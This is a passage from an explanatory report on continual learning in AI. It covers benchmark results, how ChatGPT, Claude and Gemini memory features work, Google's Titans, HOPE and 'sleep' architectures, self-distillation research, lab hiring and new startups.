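| ACE | – | 8.6% | – | – | – |

With Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, no purpose-built memory system clearly beat keeping everything in context, and most did worse. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with the notepad than with everything in context. ACE was the most expensive system at $62.80 a run, while Gemini 3 Flash achieved nearly twice ACE's gain for $7.60. The margins of error are several percentage points, so the ranking of the top systems is uncertain. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard with somewhat different figures on its *Continual Learning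 Bench* page. The best gain there is 24.1%, and GPT-5.4 with a notepad gains 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper.

The benchmark does not show that 25% is a quarter of what a person would learn, because nobody has published a human score. Snorkel AI is working on one for some of the tasks. The maximum reward may also be impossible to earn, since even a perfect learner would have to explore the database before answering the first question, and again after the tables changed.

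The systems' mistakes are more informative than their average result. In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Snorkel AI's transcript of an August talk, lead researcher Parth Asawa described an agent that forecast too many sales of bed frames and then too few. It then went back to its first forecast, where most people would have tried something in between. Another agent wrongly dismissed new patient data as belonging to a different study. Systems also kept relying on their old picture of a database after being told that it had changed. In all three cases the information they needed was already in the context window, so a longer window would not have helped.

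The codebase result bears on Amodei's argument that coding agents don't need months of experience because they can read the code. In this task, the reward depends on how few steps the agent takes, and the top-ranked system did about equally well with and without memory of its earlier work. In a June interview, Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa said that a coding agent may run 60 commands at the start of each session to find its way around. A person stops needing to do this after one or two tasks. Reading the code does make up for missing experience, as Amodei says, but the agent has to reread it every session.

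### Newer models and other benchmarks

In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only those 12 combinations of model and memory, so there were no official scores for GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude models. However, Asawa told Snorkel AI that Anthropic had run the benchmark on systems that manage their own memory, and that Fable 5 beat both Opus and Sonnet.

Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn't Enough*, a summary of a post by Lance Martin, suggests why. On the database task, Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded its failures and guessed at the causes, but rarely used those notes again. Opus 4.7 wrote down what it thought the tables meant and marked what it was unsure of, but checked only 7 to 33% of these notes. Fable 5 checked up to 73%, then turned the results into general rules that it consulted later. These percentages describe how the models kept notes and are not gain scores, but they suggest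 that note-taking improves as models do, which is what Lambert and Mowshowitz expected.

Other groups have built similar tests. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, object that most existing benchmarks test whether agents can find and reason about facts in long conversations or documents. Their benchmark uses controlled streams of tasks in coding, online research and reasoning about language, designed to test an agent's memory and whether it can combine what it learned from separate tasks. An agent that remembers everything can still do badly if irrelevant experience interferes.

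*ContinualSkillBench* (August 2026) has five domains, each with 100 linked tasks of increasing difficulty. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and domain. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) imitates office work shared between a person and an AI, and agents must pass each level to unlock the next. It found that continual learning is a major difficulty for current agents. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to AI research, testing whether earlier projects improve later ones. Each task is a whole project in which the agent forms hypotheses, runs code and chooses a final solution.

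Asawa and colleagues tested no system that changes its weights, so their results cannot settle whether learning in the weights would beat learning in context. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared the two and favoured changing the weights, but it used only one small model. Asawa told Snorkel AI that he expected the cruder failures of context-based systems to disappear during 2026. But he bets that changing the weights can ultimately achieve more, because a model that has itself changed will also explore differently the next time. In his August talk he asked whether keeping everything in context would start to fail over hundreds or thousands of problems, as in a human career.

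## What the labs sell as memory

Most of the memory systems in these benchmarks keep text outside the model and put it back into the context window later. The memory features in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work in much the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic often advertise this as learning, although Altman and Amodei have said in interviews that their models do not learn continuously.

### From a short list to "dreaming"

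Brockman told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT had "no memory" when it came out in 2022. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of memory with a small share of users on 13 February 2024, and by September the feature was available to free, paying and business users. OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates the full launch to April 2024. The first version kept a list of short notes called saved memories. According to *Dreaming*, the model usually added a note only after a strong cue, such as a user telling it to remember a trip to Singapore in July.

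In April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. OpenAI had added a background process called dreaming, which reads the chat history and writes up what seems worth keeping. Altman wrote that the feature pointed towards "ai systems that get to know you over your life", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI began releasing a rebuilt version, Dreaming V3, to paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott (2026). It had cut the computing power needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth, so it could start offering them the feature too.

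Anthropic started later and was more cautious. In August 2025 it let users ask Claude to search their old chats. A spokesperson said this was not persistent memory and that Claude would not build a profile of the user, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. On 11 September Anthropic added automatic memory for business customers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Individual subscribers got it on 23 October 2025 and free users on 2 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. At first Claude summarised a user's chats once a day. Since 10 July 2026 it has kept separate entries that it reads and updates during a conversation, and since 25 August it has shared them with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks.

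Google's Gemini was already storing past chats and using them unprompted when Claude's memory launched, according to VentureBeat. In January 2026 Google added Personal Intelligence, which puts the user's data into the context window.

### One preference, from March to May

One of OpenAI's examples from 2024 is a user who likes meeting notes to have headlines and bullets, with the action items at the bottom. Suppose this user mentions the preference in March and needs notes on another meeting in May. In the original version of ChatGPT's memory, this is what happened:

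1. At the start of the March chat, ChatGPT's software gave the model a set of instructions that included a tool called "bio" for saving information. Willison, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, described this design as "delightfully simple".
2. The user mentioned the preference. The model decided whether to save it, unless the user had told it to.
3. The model sent "bio" a short line, such as "Prefers meeting notes with headlines and bullets, action items last". The software stored this text with the user's account, where the user could read or delete it.
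4. When the user opened a new chat in May, the software copied the saved lines into the context window before the user typed anything.
5. The user pasted in a rough record of the meeting and asked for notes. The model read the request together with the saved line and put the action items last.

The last step is ordinary in-context learning, so the result would have been much the same if the user had typed the preference again.

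With dreaming, a background process selects what to save, so the user no longer has to say "remember". If the user asks for bullets in several chats, the process can save that preference and revise the note later. Retrieval has also become more selective. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches the user's history only when it predicts that the search will help. It may also use files and connected apps such as Gmail.

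Claude saves the preference under a topic. It can also find the March chat itself using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of text and copies relevant passages into the context window. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these searches show up in the conversation. Willison liked being able to see exactly when and how Claude used earlier chats, which addressed his main complaint about ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT now lists sources under some of its answers, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the response.

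If the user deletes only the March chat or only the saved note, ChatGPT may still find the preference in the other. OpenAI tells users to delete both, along with any other copy in a file or connected app.

The accountant's equivalent of this preference is the meaning of "NR". Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* describes a separate memory for each project, so one firm's codes can be kept out of another firm's accounts. But Claude won't save financial account numbers, even when asked, so the accountant would have to supply those some other way.

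### Memory for agents

Anthropic also sells memory to developers who build their own agents. On 29 September 2025, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced a memory tool that lets Claude create, read, change and delete files in a folder the developer controls. Claude decides what to write and when to read it.

In an internal test on complex searches, Anthropic's agents performed 39% better with both the memory tool and context editing, which clears old results from the context window. Context editing alone gave a 29% improvement, so it accounted for most of the gain. Anthropic does not say how much of the rest came from lessons Claude carried between sessions.

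Claude Code has two kinds of memory file. The user writes one, with standing instructions for the project, and Claude writes the other, based on the user's corrections and what it discovers while working. At the start of each session, the software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of Claude's own notes. At about four characters per token, 25 KB is some 6,000 tokens, less than 1% of a million-token window. Anthropic says Claude treats memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", so it may not follow them.

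Skill files contain instructions for a repeatable task. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025 as a way to teach Claude a user's own workflows, and in December it published an open standard so that the same skill could work with other companies' AI. A plugin it launched with Salesforce in September 2026 came with 37 ready-made sales skills. These give a company's assistant new abilities on the first day, but the assistant has not learned them from doing the company's work. That month Anthropic also began offering business customers reports on which repeated patterns in a team's work might be worth turning into skills.

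In 2026 Anthropic added memory to Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's computers. *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide, dates the memory feature to 23 April and a dreaming feature to 6 May. Dreaming runs on a schedule, reviewing past sessions and existing notes for patterns and rewriting the notes. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), it can find recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have settled on, and preferences shared across a team. The developer can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first.

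This is a small version of what Patel predicted, where copies of a model pool what they learn in different jobs. Here the copies all work for one customer and share text files.

The labs' dreaming improves the model's notes, though the name suggests more than that. Karpathy and Hassabis both compared the ability models lack to what the brain does during sleep, and Karpathy meant a process that changes the brain's own weights. Patel's own idea of dreaming would also change the model's weights. He had heard of a dreaming feature in leaked source code for Claude Code and guessed that it would mostly consist of the model writing files for itself, which fairly describes the version Anthropic released for Managed Agents.

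### The three tests applied

| Product | Does the change last? | New knowledge or ability from little experience? | Do old abilities survive? | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Yes | Knowledge, but no sign of new skill | Yes, though a bad note can spoil an answer | No |
| Gemini memory | Yes | Knowledge, but no sign of new skill | Yes, with the same risk | No |
| Claude memory in chat and Cowork | Yes | Knowledge, but no sign of new skill | Yes, with the same risk | No |
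| Claude memory and dreaming for agents | Yes | Probably some skill, by customers' own figures | Yes, with the same risk | No |
| Skill files | Yes | Yes, but usually a person writes the lesson | Yes, but old advice can hold back a newer model | No |
| Cursor Tab | Yes | Skill, but from an enormous amount of experience | Unclear | Yes, for everyone at once |

All of these products pass the test of persistence, at least until the user deletes the note or the software drops it, but they do much less well on skill. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes tests of whether ChatGPT's memory carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays up to date. In one example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what is compatible, while with memory it knows the camera, housing and flashes, and recommends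 a particular part. This is very useful, but a new model given the same list of equipment could do just as well. OpenAI does not describe any test of whether ChatGPT gets better at a task by doing it repeatedly for the same person.

The best evidence of a gain in skill comes from companies that use Managed Agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, reported that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests with dreaming. Its agents had remembered workarounds for problems with particular file types and tools. New employees learn such workarounds in their first few weeks, so it seems reasonable to call this on-the-job learning.

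These figures are hard to interpret. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so Harvey's must have started at about 17% or lower. Its agents had been failing most of these tasks, perhaps because of a few obstacles that one good note could remove. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks either company tried or whether the agents kept improving after the first few lessons. On *Continual Learning Bench*, the best systems achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

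Notes do not change the model's weights, so they cannot cause catastrophic forgetting in the network. But notes can get lost. When Anthropic moved users to its new memory system in 2026, it gave them until 9 September to export their old memory and paste back anything Claude seemed to have forgotten. Notes can also stop being useful, as OpenAI found when skills its staff had written made Astra perform worse.

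None of the memory features changes the model's weights for an individual user. OpenAI may train later models on chats and memories from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on business customers' data. This training could improve a future model for everyone, but it would be a poor way to teach ChatGPT how one person likes meeting notes.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, also titled *When Memories Get Good*, accepts that a model with notes becomes more intelligent only when the company releases the next version, but argues that this is enough because the new model can inherit the old one's notes and improve them. In its example, an agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each. If half of a million-token window is free for notes, that half fills up in 50 days, by which time a better model may be out. The numbers are invented and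 described as close to a worst case. At that rate, Claude Code's allowance for notes would fill up within a day, so its notes have to be much shorter or refer to longer files elsewhere.

### Stale and stray notes

Saved memories go out of date. A user who asks for a restaurant in Singapore may still get Singapore restaurants after flying home, because the note doesn't change when the trip ends. Old notes could also contradict each other, and users had to fix them by hand. OpenAI's dreaming process now rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

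This seems to have helped. According to AESOP Academy (2026), the 2025 system scored 67.9% on factual recall in OpenAI's internal tests, and the new one scored 82.8%. Failures fell by almost half, but the new system still failed about one time in six. The improvement may come from better software as well as better models.

Models also often bring up notes that have nothing to do with the request. *Prosaic Continual Learning* attributes this to both how models write notes and how they read them. To write a good note, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and predict how that copy will react to a few words about it. ChatGPT's early memory saved many irrelevant details. Models also had to learn that a note is not necessarily important just because it appears at the start of the context window. Kimi K2.5 had apparently not learned this when it kept mentioning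 the apple.

The essay reports that newer models handle notes much better, but this is one user's experience. OpenAI's tests, as *Dreaming* describes them, measure whether ChatGPT uses a memory when it should, but don't separately score whether it leaves out irrelevant ones. ChatGPT does have a "Don't mention this again" button, which suggests that irrelevant memories are still a problem. The essay proposes using RL to train models to write better notes, though its author had not tried this. A model would finish a task and write notes, and then fresh copies would attempt both similar and unrelated tasks with those notes in context. The model would score well only if its notes helped with the similar tasks and did no harm on the others.

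### Why Cursor Tab learns one thing for everyone

Cursor's Tab feature does change the model's weights. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. It handles the more than 400 million requests a day that Patel mentioned. The next programmer benefits without anyone writing or retrieving a note.

Tab needs so many requests because each one changes the weights only slightly, and what it learns is reliable only when a great many examples agree. A programmer who triggers 1,000 suggestions a day would take about 1,100 years to produce as many examples as all of Cursor's users produce in one day.

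Cursor avoids this problem by pooling all its users' data, which works because they want roughly the same thing from Tab. An edit one programmer accepts is usually a good guide to what another would accept in similar code. Where their styles differ, the model can match the style of the open file.

The accountant's correction is a harder case, because "NR" means different things at different firms. One shared model could usefully learn only to check which firm is using it, and it would still need that firm's meaning in its context window. A separate set of weights for each firm would remove the conflict, but each set could learn from only one firm's corrections. Separate weights would also be expensive to run, which is partly why Vinyals preferred files.

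Tab therefore shows that a company can safely keep training a model on what its users do, at least for one narrow task with quick feedback. It doesn't show that a model can learn a particular job by doing it for a few weeks. The memory features can store a correction after a user makes it once, but they mostly record what the user said and don't make the model any better at the work.

### What the companies call it

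OpenAI has used the word "learn" to describe memory since the beginning. In 2024 it told business customers that memory "can learn your style and preferences", and in 2026 it wrote that dreaming allows ChatGPT "to learn from many conversations".

Altman was using a stricter standard when he said in August 2025 that GPT-5 did not continuously learn after release. By then ChatGPT had offered saved memories for more than a year and the first version of dreaming for four months, so he evidently did not count either as continuous learning. In May he had told an audience that anything short of his trillion-token context was "a compromise off that platonic ideal", according to Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025). Brockman's view in September 2026 was much closer to the company's advertising, since he considered whether memories go into the weights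 a detail.

Anthropic's language became bolder within a year. In August 2025 its spokesperson said that chat search was not persistent memory. In April 2026 the company announced that agents could "learn from every session", and it published a customer's statement that the feature puts "continuous learning into production at scale". The statement repeats Rakuten's 97% figure, so it presumably came from Rakuten. In May, Anthropic advertised dreaming as a way to build "self-improving agents", and it called them "self-learning systems" in its description of a session at its developer conference (Anthropic, 2026).

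Two months before the April announcement, Amodei told Douthat that Anthropic's agents do not learn continuously and that every copy has the same fixed weights. That was still true of the agents Anthropic advertised in April. Its wording is defensible, because an agent that stops repeating a mistake has learned something in the everyday sense. But Amodei had also told Patel that there was a good chance of solving continual learning in the next year or two, and a customer who saw both that forecast and the announcement might reasonably think Anthropic had solved it in two months.

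Hassabis was plainer about the difference when he called Google's Personal Intelligence baby steps.

Patel predicted that the labs would release something in 2026 and call it continual learning. Managed Agents closely fits that prediction, although the words "continuous learning" came from a customer.

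## What the labs publish, fund and hire for

Hassabis wants a model that changes as it learns, and Google has published several designs for one. Google was also recruiting for a continual learning team a year before Patel's essay. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed much less, but the labs keep most of their research private, so it is hard to tell how much work the two are doing on continual learning.

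### Titans: a memory that changes as the model reads

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a Google design from December 2024 that combines ordinary attention, limited to a stretch of recent text, with a small second network that retains information from earlier text. This memory network learns to produce the right value for each key, rather than storing every key and value as the KV cache does, and it keeps learning while the model runs.

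For each token, the system works out how the memory network's weights would have to change to reduce its error. The researchers call this gradient "surprise", because unexpected material produces a large one. The update is

M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t, with S_t = η·S_{t−1} − θ·∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M is the memory network's weights, x_t is the current token, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error. θ sets how much the current surprise counts. η carries some of the earlier surprise forward, so the network also remembers what came just after a surprising moment. The model adjusts θ and η to suit the text, and a separate decay mechanism removes old material to make room.

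If the accountant explains early in a long document that "NR" means "not reconciled", the memory network could still supply that meaning after the explanation has left the attention window. The tests measure memory within a single sequence, so they don't show whether the network would retain the meaning in a later session.

The Titans models had between 170 million and 760 million weights. At the largest size, the best versions averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 48.6% for a comparable transformer. One version found a particular word in 16,000 tokens of distracting text 95% of the time, while three other designs that also compress their input never found it. A fine-tuned Titans model also beat GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned for the test, at reasoning about facts scattered through very long documents.

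Other researchers had trouble checking these results. *Titans Revisited* (2025), which rebuilt the model, notes that Google's team released no code and left several design choices unclear.

### Nested Learning and HOPE

Titans has one part that learns quickly and another that stays fixed after training. In November 2025, Google presented a design with parts that learn at several speeds in between.

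In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe two extremes in an ordinary transformer. Attention takes in new text immediately but loses it when the session ends, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in pretraining, never change afterward. Their HOPE model replaces these layers with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. A block with a chunk size of 512 collects corrections over 512 tokens and then updates its weights once, while a slower block might wait for several thousand. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it and can pass it back.

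HOPE puts this chain after a modified Titans memory that also learns how to adjust its own updates. The researchers trained versions with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The results are mixed when the comparison includes a transformer:

| Test (scores in %) | Transformer | Titans | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight language and common-sense tests, 1.3 billion weights | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
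| Finding a passkey in 16,000 tokens | 79.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding a number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Finding the right line among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), the company's announcement, credits HOPE with "superior memory management" on long texts. Its chart for those tests compares HOPE with Titans and two other compressed-memory designs but omits the transformer, which did much better on two of the three retrieval tests in the table. Compressed memory loses detail, but an accountant's assistant needs to retrieve exact figures. Another version of HOPE keeps full attention and roughly matches the transformer, so a developer could add the slower blocks without losing precise recall.

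The tests of continual learning used larger models. The team converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights into HOPE models and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the models sorted customers' requests into up to 150 categories, and HOPE did better than the same Llama models using only in-context learning. In another, the models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in context. When the languages were learned one after the other, the ordinary model lost almost everything it had gained. The HOPE version with three extra memory levels nearly matched the ordinary model's performance when it learned each language separately.

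The roboticist Chris Paxton told Transformer that a model with 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". He was describing only the models Google trained from scratch, so he slightly understated the evidence. But even a model with 8 billion weights is less than a hundredth of Gemini 3 Pro's estimated size, and sorting requests is much simpler than learning a job.

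Bing Liu told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He also thought that a system with several parts learning at once would be hard to control, because nobody would know which part had caused a mistake.

The researchers largely agree with him about forgetting. The announcement proposes to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting, but Ali Behrouz and colleagues conclude in the paper that it is not "solved" in general. They consider it a natural consequence of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more. When an investor asked Behrouz whether his results were enough for continual learning, he said they might be, "but I doubt that".

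### Google adds sleep

Behrouz's next design tries to deal with the limited capacity. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Models Need Sleep* that HOPE's method only postpones forgetting, because the model keeps new knowledge at the same level of detail in the same amount of space. They propose that a model alternate between a waking phase, when it takes in new material, and a sleeping phase, when it takes in little or nothing and reorganises what it has already learned.

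Sleep has two stages. The first unlocks unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned, while the older weights stay unchanged. In the second, called dreaming, the model uses RL to generate its own practice material, mainly about what it has just learned. This is close to what Karpathy said language models lack, and it goes much further than the "dreaming" in ChatGPT and Claude. The paper reports that sleep helps in its experiments, which cover new facts, learning from a few examples, long texts and continual learning.

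Growing the network is a sensible way to deal with limited capacity, but the model has to hold more weights as it learns. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, giving each user a growing set of weights would be even less practical than the fixed personal sets that Vinyals wanted to avoid.

### Self-distillation: from the session into the weights

Self-distillation is a simpler approach because it keeps the existing architecture. It trains a model to work without an explanation that was previously in its context.

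Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested a version in January 2026. Applied to the accountant's payments, it would work like this:

1. The model receives Tuesday's list of payments without any explanation of "NR", and writes an answer. In this role it is the student.
2. A second copy of the model receives the same list together with an example of a correctly sorted one. This copy is the teacher.
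3. The teacher reads the student's answer one token at a time. At each point, it calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The process repeats with other lists. Afterwards, the student should sort payments correctly with no example in its context.

The quantity that training reduces is the average, over the student's own answers y, of

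log [ π_student(y | x) ÷ π_teacher(y | x, c) ]

where x is the task, c is the example, and π is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Suppose the student gives "non-refundable" a probability of 70% and the teacher gives it 2%. The natural logarithm of 0.70 ÷ 0.02 is about 3.6, so there is strong pressure to change. Where the two agree, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is nothing to correct. In practice, the researchers got better results by measuring the difference in the opposite direction, from the teacher to the student.

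Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy someone else's answers, which can change how it writes and damage unrelated abilities. Self-distillation instead corrects the model's own answers, using a teacher that stays much closer to the original model. In one comparison, the teacher's distance from the original was 0.68 on a standard measure, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

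The main test of new knowledge used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 7 billion weights and had not been trained on these articles.

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
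| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No new training, but the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. The model's high score on such questions suggests that it could use the facts and had not just memorised answers. Working from its weights alone, it did almost as well as a copy that had not been trained on the article but could read it while answering. Previously, knowledge gained this way lasted only as long as a session.

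The team also taught one model three skills in turn: science questions, software tools and medical reasoning. The model kept its earlier skills when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined once training moved on. Karpathy had warned that models trained on their own output lose variety. Shenfeld and colleagues checked for this by allowing up to 128 attempts at each question, and the improvement persisted, so the model had not simply become more repetitive.

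But the method needs good examples to learn from, and the researchers leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. The accountant gave one explanation, not a set of correctly sorted lists. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions that give the teacher feedback on an attempt the student has already made. This is closer to how the accountant corrected the model, though someone would still have to decide which feedback to trust.

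Self-distillation also takes about two and a half times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. On science questions, it scored lower than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. This trend is promising for the labs' much larger models, because a model that makes better use of its context is a better teacher.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that distillation methods accumulate knowledge steadily but struggle to replace outdated facts. If the firm gave "NR" a new meaning, for example, the model might keep using the old one. *iSDFT*, a September 2026 follow-up, points out that the original method treats the teacher as the complete solution at every step, which favours learning new things over preserving old ones.

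The January experiment came from MIT and ETH Zurich, and its funders included Google and Amazon. Anthropic researchers described an early form of its method, context distillation, in 2022, and Google's sleep design uses distillation to move knowledge into slower blocks. Meta has published a different way to change the weights, the sparse memory method that reduced forgetting in the trivia experiment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable method for learning after release.

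### Whom the labs hire

Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Continual Learning* (2024), an advertisement posted on 30 May, sought a senior engineer for the company's "Continual Learning Team" to work on "large-scale continual learning", so the company's interest in the problem evidently did not come from Patel.

Later job advertisements describe the work in more detail. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Autonomous Agents*, which closed on 2 March 2026, invited applicants interested in "the continual consolidation of experience into model parameters", using methods such as distillation and RL. It also listed faster adaptation while a model is running. On 25 June 2026, the company advertised a post in Toronto, *Research Scientist, Memory, Reasoning and Continual Learning, DeepMind*, with duties that included helping to "mitigate catastrophic forgetting" and improving sample efficiency.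 The post also covered long context windows and retrieval, so DeepMind was pursuing both approaches in the debate over whether a model should store what it learns in its parameters or outside them.

Similar advertisements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are harder to find, but this is weak evidence that they don't do the work. OpenAI's careers page has listed 750 openings, and a researcher on continual learning could have a more general title. Titles are an unreliable guide even at Google DeepMind. The duties listed for its *Research Engineer, Continual Learning, DeepMind* post in London don't mention continual learning, while its Autonomous Agents advertisement describes the work closely without mentioning it in the title.

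A job advertisement shows that a lab wanted to fill a post, but not how many people already work on the problem or how much computing power they get. Computing power would be the better guide if Tworek is right that this research has to be done at large scale, but no lab publishes how it divides its computing power among projects.

### Activity and statements compared

Google publishes on continual learning, admits that its methods fall short, and recruits people to work on it, which fits Hassabis's view that the problem is important and unsolved. But this doesn't show that it is a priority for Gemini, because Titans and HOPE came from Google Research, where Behrouz was a student researcher when Google announced Nested Learning.

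Publication is poor evidence that a lab thinks an idea has no commercial value. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its rivals built their companies on it. Google might therefore have published HOPE even if it worked well in a large model.

OpenAI's lack of visible research fits Brockman's view that whether memories go into the weights is a detail, but it would also fit a large secret project, so it is weak evidence either way.

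Anthropic is the hardest lab to assess. Amodei has ideas he declined to discuss, which implies unpublished work. Karpathy, its best-known recruit with views on continual learning, joined to speed up pretraining research. That research might lead to models that learn better, but it would be just as useful to a lab that planned to keep replacing its models. Anthropic has published nothing on the subject that explains why Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026.

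### New companies

Investors have also funded work on continual learning. The largest of these recent investments went to Noeri, which Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin founded in 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that Menlo Ventures led the round, which the company announced on 16 November, and that Nvidia, Cisco and Snowflake also invested.

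Noeri's system studies a company's data and how its staff work, then changes the instructions, the tools, or which model handles each step. It changes the models themselves only where that is worth the cost. The system explains each proposed change, and a person has to approve it. This approval step addresses part of the safety concern that Bengio raised with Choi at Davos, but it also limits how fast the system can learn, since someone has to read every proposal.

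Adaption Labs raised $50 million in February 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). Co-founder Sara Hooker worked at Google DeepMind and was a vice president of research at Cohere. She and her co-founder, Sudip Roy, want to build models that learn on the fly and need less computing power. NeoCognition, which came out of Ohio State University, raised $40 million to build agents that become specialists by working in a field (The Next Web, *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*). Its founders argue that current agents complete tasks as intended only about half the time.

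Oak Lab, founded by Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, has a more radical plan. The two left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start it, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants fundamentally new ideas. The lab aims to build an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives the intended size as a trillion parameters, or weights. A single Nvidia H100 chip can draw about 700 watts, and a model of that size needs many of them, so Oak Lab would need very different hardware as well as new algorithms.

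Noeri, Adaption Labs and NeoCognition have raised $200 million between them. That is enough to adapt existing models and test new methods on small ones, but probably not enough to train several frontier models from scratch, which Javed thinks a real solution requires. Noeri can avoid that cost because most of what it changes is outside the model. If its customers' systems keep improving that way, the results will support Brockman's view of the weights more than Sutton's.
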